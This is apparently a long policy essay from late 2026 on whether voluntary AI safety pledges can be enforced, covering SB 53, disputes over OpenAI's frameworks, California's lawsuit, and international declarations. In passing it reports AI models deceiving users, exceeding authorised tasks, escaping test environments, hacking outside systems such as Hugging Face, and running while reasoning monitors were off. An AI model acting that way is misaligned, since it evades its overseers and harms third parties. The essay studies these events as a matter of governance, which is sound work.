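Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation he had with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. So the companies wrote their own duties under the accord. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

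The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" has four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing independently, and an independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

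The accord has no penalty and no timetable but, unlike the 2023 commitments, it has somebody assigned to follow it up. The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director are to run a working group on the accord. That week the task force's leaders also warned the companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear how they would enforce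 the warning.

On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Step in the September accord | What the companies promised in December | By |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
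| | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent external auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept to the dates, because every date was still in the future when the White House announced it. But a vague text did acquire dates within ten weeks, whereas the parties to the NPT waited 25 years for their first firm disarmament deadline and got it only because the nuclear powers needed their votes.

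The accord sets deadlines for the steps that are easiest to carry out. Each company must hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, and anyone can ask it for the auditor's name. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, and the December terms do not require anyone to publish the result. The standards due in January are each company's own "minimum internal standards", so an auditor may end up checking a company against requirements it set itself. Gallagher had already warned in the spring that auditing does little good if "the standards being audited against are hollow". The board committee need only "aim" to meet.

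*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American regulator of medical devices, and describes the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as the weakest design. These are one analyst's ratings, but Rost's test of accountability is sensible. It requires that somebody can see the conduct, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences. The task force can now demand reasons from the six companies, but it has shown no sign of imposing consequences, and how much it can see will depend on what the companies and their auditors pass on.

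### Models held back

Some of the companies' recent conduct suggests the opposite. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

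Two months later Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Both decisions probably cost money, though how much is debatable. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost only weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller research during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Still, these are the first cases in which leading developers publicly gave up time at the frontier for safety, and of everything in the record, they best fit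 the argument that pledges matter.

OpenAI made its decision the day before the September accord, so the company's older promises are more likely than the accord to have caused it. Jain said the model failed a company standard, and OpenAI might not have had that standard, or the tests to apply it, without spending three years writing frameworks.

But those promises were also in force earlier in the year. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, OpenAI behaved quite differently in the spring and the autumn under the same pledges. In between, its models had broken into other companies' systems and the public had noticed.

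Public opinion was hostile by then, and congressional elections were six weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to hold back the model. A model that deceives its users and strays beyond its instructions is a poor product, and a company whose models have already hacked strangers has legal reasons to avoid a repeat. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that it would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". These other motives do not make the safety concerns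 insincere, but they make the decision weak evidence that pledges bind behaviour. Much the same pressures explain the signing of the accord the next day.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to attribute to a promise. In February the company withdrew its public promise to pause under certain conditions. Nine months later it slowed down, though no published rule required it to. By then Amodei had become the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development, and it would have been awkward to keep asking for restraint without showing any. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, with a prospectus warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A reputation for care is worth a good deal to such a company, but losing six weeks to rivals is expensive.

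Voluntary commitments in a sense depend on reputation, so it is hard to separate the effect of a pledge from that of public pressure. A company that has told everyone it puts safety first has more to lose when people catch it doing otherwise. That would explain why the restraint came after the hacking incidents, when people were watching, and why so many of the disputes over frameworks came earlier, when few outside the field were. If so, the restraint may not last once public attention fades.

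Anthropic's postponed training run is due to begin in January, when the six companies must have their minimum control standards in place. The company has not said what it will do if its improvements are not ready by then.

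## Can a company's own safety pledge be enforced in law?

AI companies have mostly judged for themselves whether they kept their safety pledges. A public pledge is rarely a contract, because a company that posts a safety framework on its website asks its readers for nothing in return. Anyone who wants a court to enforce the pledge, including someone who lost money when the company ignored it, usually needs another legal basis. Most attempts so far have been in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

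One state law penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks. Older laws against misleading the public or creating a nuisance can cover the same conduct, and charity law applies to OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it.

### California's law on frameworks

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in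 damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, when it applies safeguards, whether it uses outside assessors and how it handles models that only its own staff use.

SB 53 lets each developer decide how strict its safety commitments are. A developer could promise only light precautions, and it would comply as long as it took them. The law therefore makes a voluntary commitment enforceable without making it more demanding.

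Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's attorney general can sue, and a judge can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The state must prove that the company did not follow its framework, but not that anyone came to harm. The section provides for a fine but not for an order to withdraw a model or add a safeguard. For the smallest company with these duties, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

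An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators cut the fine and dropped the audits to meet opponents' objections. Losing the audits probably matters more, because the attorney general must now learn of breaches in some other way. Developers must send a state emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report violations. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that broke into a third party's servers would often fall outside that definition, unless it had also deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

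The attorney general's office has at least been preparing for technical cases. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's first test came within six weeks, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them and so breaking the law.

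OpenAI argued in its defence that its ambiguous wording covered only models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that substitute tests and the company's own experts had found no such autonomy, and that OpenAI was "confident" it complied with the law.

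OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, weakens this defence. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out dangerous ability. But on autonomy, which it had no robust way to measure, it treated a lack of evidence as good enough. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

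OpenAI also wrote that it monitored models in internal use asynchronously, reviewing their actions only afterwards. It said this did not give the protection that a formal safeguards report on internal use would need. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it fell short. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about what OpenAI's own framework means.

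Judges usually read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they are reluctant to fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule, since people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. That concern carries less weight here, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so before the release, which seems right.

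Acting in good faith might not protect OpenAI either. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The committee's analysis mentions no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, that might still be a violation, though the fine would presumably be smaller because the amount depends on severity.

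Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored the bill and has an interest in showing that the law works. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and nobody else could sue OpenAI under the act.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the framework commits the company to assess each new model on four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model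 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the safety reports for all three included no tiers.

OpenAI repeated that it was confident it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, although OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment that summer.

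This complaint looks harder to answer than the first, because anyone can check whether the safety reports contain the tiers. The International Court of Justice likewise found it easy to rule against Uruguay for skipping required notices, but much harder to decide whether its pulp mill was clean enough. OpenAI might reply that it had assigned the tiers privately and had promised only to assign them. But SB 53 separately requires a developer, when it releases a model, to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, including their results. Publishing nothing about loss of control would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

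Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and that the law only requires them to "follow through".

### The temptation to promise less

If a state can fine a company for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a lax one, the company's lawyers have good reason to recommend a lax one. The best evidence that this happens is the difference between OpenAI's two documents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from Encode and another advocacy group, called the newer one a "watered-down version" of the older. In the last row of the table below, which comes from the Midas Project's complaint, the newer document is more demanding.

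| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Loss of control | No assessment | One of four risks that OpenAI assesses |

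The timing fits the campaigners' suspicion, since OpenAI published the weaker document three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the stronger one. But OpenAI also had a European deadline that August, and it meant the new framework to satisfy European rules as well. One company's documents cannot show how common the practice is.

OpenAI's main reply is that it still follows the older framework. This has some support, since the campaigners acknowledge that the company paused some training and testing when Astra came close to a critical level of cyber ability. But they also note that the older framework promised an update, with safeguards for critical models, before any model reached that level. OpenAI rated Astra critical without making that update. If the newer document is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI may face no penalty under that law for breaking the older one.

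The law limits how far a company can exploit this gap. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not safely promote the older framework while ignoring it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. That makes weakening a framework embarrassing, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly loosened their policies before the law required a justification.

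A legislature could remove most of the temptation to promise less by setting minimum standards. California chose not to after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A lighter bill won Anthropic's support, although several industry groups still opposed it. The nuclear powers similarly accepted Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it left them to decide what the duty required.

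### California's suit over deception and nuisance

On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Bonta relies on two statutes that are much older than SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek civil penalties under it, while a private person can sue only after losing money or property and cannot collect penalties. To show deception, the state has to prove that a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that the company intended to mislead.

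In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly, that its test environments were strong enough to stop the models from breaking out and doing damage, and that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". He calls these statements misleading and accuses the company of ignoring its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

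No court has ruled on this, but some of OpenAI's admissions help the state. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has also acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

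Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. Courts generally do not treat a vague boast as deceptive, because nobody can prove it true or false. "Robust" monitoring is close to such a boast. A promise of constant oversight describes what the company was doing, so evidence that the monitors were off would contradict it. Deception law gives companies another reason to be vague. It also does little to make them improve, since a company can stop misleading people by correcting its statements without changing its tests.

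The other claim, public nuisance, does not depend on a pledge. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a large number of people, such as a polluted river, and public officials can ask a judge to make whoever created it clean it up. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. California has applied nuisance law very broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing the danger, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Other states are more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

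Pledges could still serve as evidence in the nuisance claim. In the lead paint case, the state had to show that the companies knew about the hazard. Bonta says that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the company's published frameworks describe the danger in detail. A company that has written at length about a risk would struggle to claim it was unaware of it, which may make other developers more careful about what they put in writing.

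### Why SB 53 is in the background

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and a plaintiff can use it to penalise a breach of another statute, so the state could still argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully under SB 53 by breaking its own framework.

The older statutes also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Headwaters Wire, the state wants an injunction, the surrender of money made through unlawful conduct, an end to the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California judges have wide discretion in counting violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against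 Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, in a case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

A lawsuit should also help the state get evidence. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can order the company to produce more. Outside campaigners cannot compel the company to hand over evidence and had to build their complaints from published documents.

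*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta did report incidents of their own that summer, which is a reasonable point about how much care a competent developer takes. But it does not answer the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

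### Elon Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Charity law treats this open-ended promise more strictly than an ordinary company's mission statement, because a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing that duty. Others can sue only in limited circumstances, and even a donor may struggle to establish the right to sue.

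Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, sued the company, claiming that it had taken his money and then abandoned its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, a jury found that he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for open-ended pledges. When a builder misses a completion date, it is clear when the client's time to sue began to run. A mission with no deadline can erode through a series of arguable decisions over many years. There may be little to sue over at first, and by the time the proof is clear it may be too late.

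The trial did produce useful evidence from Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had resisted. After the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta, asking him to investigate possible conflicts of interest in OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras and to confirm that the nonprofit's oversight was strong enough. People who cannot sue on a charity's behalf can do little more than ask the attorney general to act.

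### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and a stake of about 26%, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the change. They used that leverage to get about 20 commitments from OpenAI, much as the non-nuclear states had used the 1995 vote on extending the NPT.

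In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding matters of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the power to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

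In some ways this agreement is stronger than any safety framework. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. Both sides also agreed in advance that a San Francisco court would settle any dispute, a kind of clause that Article VI lacks. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

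Delaware obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her staff are "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain. The beneficiaries themselves have no equivalent right to sue under the California agreement, which applies only to the parties who signed it.

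The rule about directors' motives would be hard to enforce. The state would need to prove that a director had weighed profits in a safety decision, and a careful director can always give another reason. The US labour board has the same difficulty with employers who attend every meeting but never intend to agree. Other terms are far easier to check. For example, within a year the nonprofit had to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one.

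The September review by Not For Private Gain shows how little outsiders can verify. The group rated five of the 20 terms it reviewed as clearly met. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach, and it could not conclude that OpenAI was keeping the other seven. It called three of those seven "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission. The group had opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it gave OpenAI credit where it could.

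Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him as calling the nonprofit's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed releases is partial evidence against his view. But the committee already had the power to halt a release, and the 2025 agreement recorded an existing practice, so the testimony does not show that the agreement caused the delays. The agreement did add a duty to warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

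California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions in the deal ensured "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later he accused the company of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but the title page of his lawsuit does not mention the agreement. He may have preferred to rely on statutes with set penalties and a long record in court rather than on an untested promise about directors' motives. If so, a general law against misleading people can be more useful than a safety pledge, even one with a named enforcer and an agreed court.

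### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union has gone further than California in specifying what a framework must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way of doing so. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

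The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. This probably explains why that document includes loss of control and the older one does not. An external minimum can therefore lead a company to promise more, as well as make its promises binding, even if OpenAI has not published the resulting risk tiers.

Only the European Commission can enforce these duties, although scientific advisers can alert it to a danger and businesses that build on a model can complain. The Commission can demand information, test a model and, if necessary, have it taken off the market. It can fine a signatory only for breaching the act, not simply for breaking the code, but it takes the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

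New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have imposed a duty of care, forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and leaving judges to decide what was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law instead follows California in requiring companies to publish and obey their own frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

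| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Who sets the standard | The company | The company | The act, with detail in the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
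| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; the act allows fines from August 2026 |

The difference in fines is large. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million.

A comprehensive federal AI bill was also before Congress in mid-November 2026. Barmann notes that it had not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. A federal law could restore the independent checks that California's legislators dropped, for instance by having approved outside verifiers test whether developers keep to their frameworks. It could also override state laws such as SB 53, in which case the strength of any replacement would matter a great deal. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

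## What can be expected of vague international AI pledges?

California's attorney general can sue an AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but nobody has a similar power over governments. Since 2023, governments have nonetheless made one another a series of promises about AI, nearly all of them open-ended.

### What governments have promised

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park (UK government, 2023). In the main passage on developers in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the governments "affirm" that whoever builds the most powerful models has "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. They also "encourage" everyone involved to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities, but neither statement commits a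 government to do anything itself.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, went further at the AI Seoul Summit six months later. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) begins with the usual language, as ministers "affirm the need" to work together. But Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that they also committed to developing shared thresholds for when a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check that promise, and the Paris summit's statement contained no thresholds.

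About 60 governments, including China's, endorsed the 2025 Paris statement, in which they "affirm" priorities such as open and inclusive AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both countries then joined China and more than 80 other signatories in endorsing the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. That declaration had more signatories than the Paris statement but committed them to very little. They "take note" of several voluntary initiatives, mostly on access to AI, and on safety they rely largely on voluntary measures by industry.

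Governments chose stronger words after the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside computer systems. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which is odd wording, since testing is voluntary for companies unless a government requires it. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds.

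The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the most demanding of these texts. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. But they need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

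*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states and ten companies that signed on the first day. The Dutch list a day later had nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

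None of these declarations is legally binding. Their modest titles are not enough to show this, because in 1994 the ICJ treated the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement. The word "commit" in the Paris Call could be used to argue that it is binding too. But governments signed it alongside companies, which cannot make treaties, and the governments did not publish identical texts. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for progress on "verification", while the Canadian version omits the word. Diplomats would have resolved this difference before signing if they had thought they were creating law.

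### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and their governments have put little in writing about restraining them. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In China's account of the visit, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

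Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

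*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that no written statement from the summit included the agreement, and that neither government has explained how it would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that one switches a system on in the morning and reads its report at night. Xi and President Joe Biden were clearer in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

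The incident channel is the easiest of these promises to assess, at least for the two governments, because each will eventually learn of some accidents on the other side and can check whether it received a warning.

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has produced the only general treaty on AI. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed it. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. More than a year after it opened, too few had done so. Until a treaty takes effect, a state that has signed it is obliged only not to defeat its purpose.

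The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's experimental models were still in testing when they attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so lawyers could dispute whether the treaty would cover a similar case. Each government may either apply the treaty's rules to private companies or take other suitable measures.

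Many of the remaining duties require parties only to try. For example, a party must "assess the need for" a ban on AI uses it considers incompatible with human rights. A government could comply by holding a review, even if it banned nothing.

### Comparison with Article VI

Article VI of the NPT had little effect on arsenals, even though the treaty has several features that make promises easier to enforce. Most AI agreements have fewer of these features.

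| | NPT, including Article VI | Summit declarations, 2023–26 | Paris Call | US–China statements | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | None | None | None | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| Bargain | Non-nuclear states gave up the bomb | None | Hinted at: disclosure by companies, clearer liability rules from governments | Each side would warn the other | None, since parties owe similar duties |
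| Fixed review | Normally every five years | No fixed cycle | None | One meeting due by November 2026 | Conference of the parties, with regular reports |
| Verification | Inspections of non-nuclear states only | None | Outside evaluation, with qualifications | None announced | National oversight bodies |
| States able to withhold something | Yes, until the 1995 vote on extension | No | Not yet | Each has things the other wants | No |

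No inspectors check whether the nuclear powers are negotiating in good faith, as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, so the treaty's advantage over the Paris Call in verification is smaller than it looks. If the Call's signatories opened their models to independent evaluators, they would accept more scrutiny of their main promise than the nuclear powers ever have.

The lack of leverage matters most, because the 1995 extension vote won the non-nuclear states their firmest concessions. Most governments now have no comparable vote over AI, but AI companies do have customers in their countries. In a message to a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles for access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted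 governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could hardly insist on that alone, but the EU's single market is big enough that most developers would want to stay in it.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which are important to China, but it does so to stay ahead and has not publicly offered to relax the limits in return for safety measures.

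### What the record predicts

If AI pledges follow the course of Article VI, governments will hold meetings, publish reports and sign further declarations, but show little restraint beyond what they would have chosen anyway.

So far, vague AI pledges have mostly been followed by research and new institutions rather than constraints. After Bletchley, governments set up AI safety institutes, commissioned an international scientific report and linked their institutes in a network. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, where its scientific panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). This work has some value, since governments cannot limit a danger they do not know how to measure. But Britain created the team that became its institute months before it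 hosted the Bletchley summit, so the declaration cannot have been the reason for creating it. The Seoul thresholds would have been a real constraint, but governments did not produce them on time. In November 2026 the Paris Call's signatories were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluating models.

The US government's record also shows how easily a government can abandon a declaration. It endorsed the 2023 and 2024 declarations, rejected the 2025 one after a change of president, and endorsed the next. By contrast, a state that wants to leave the NPT must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events led it to withdraw.

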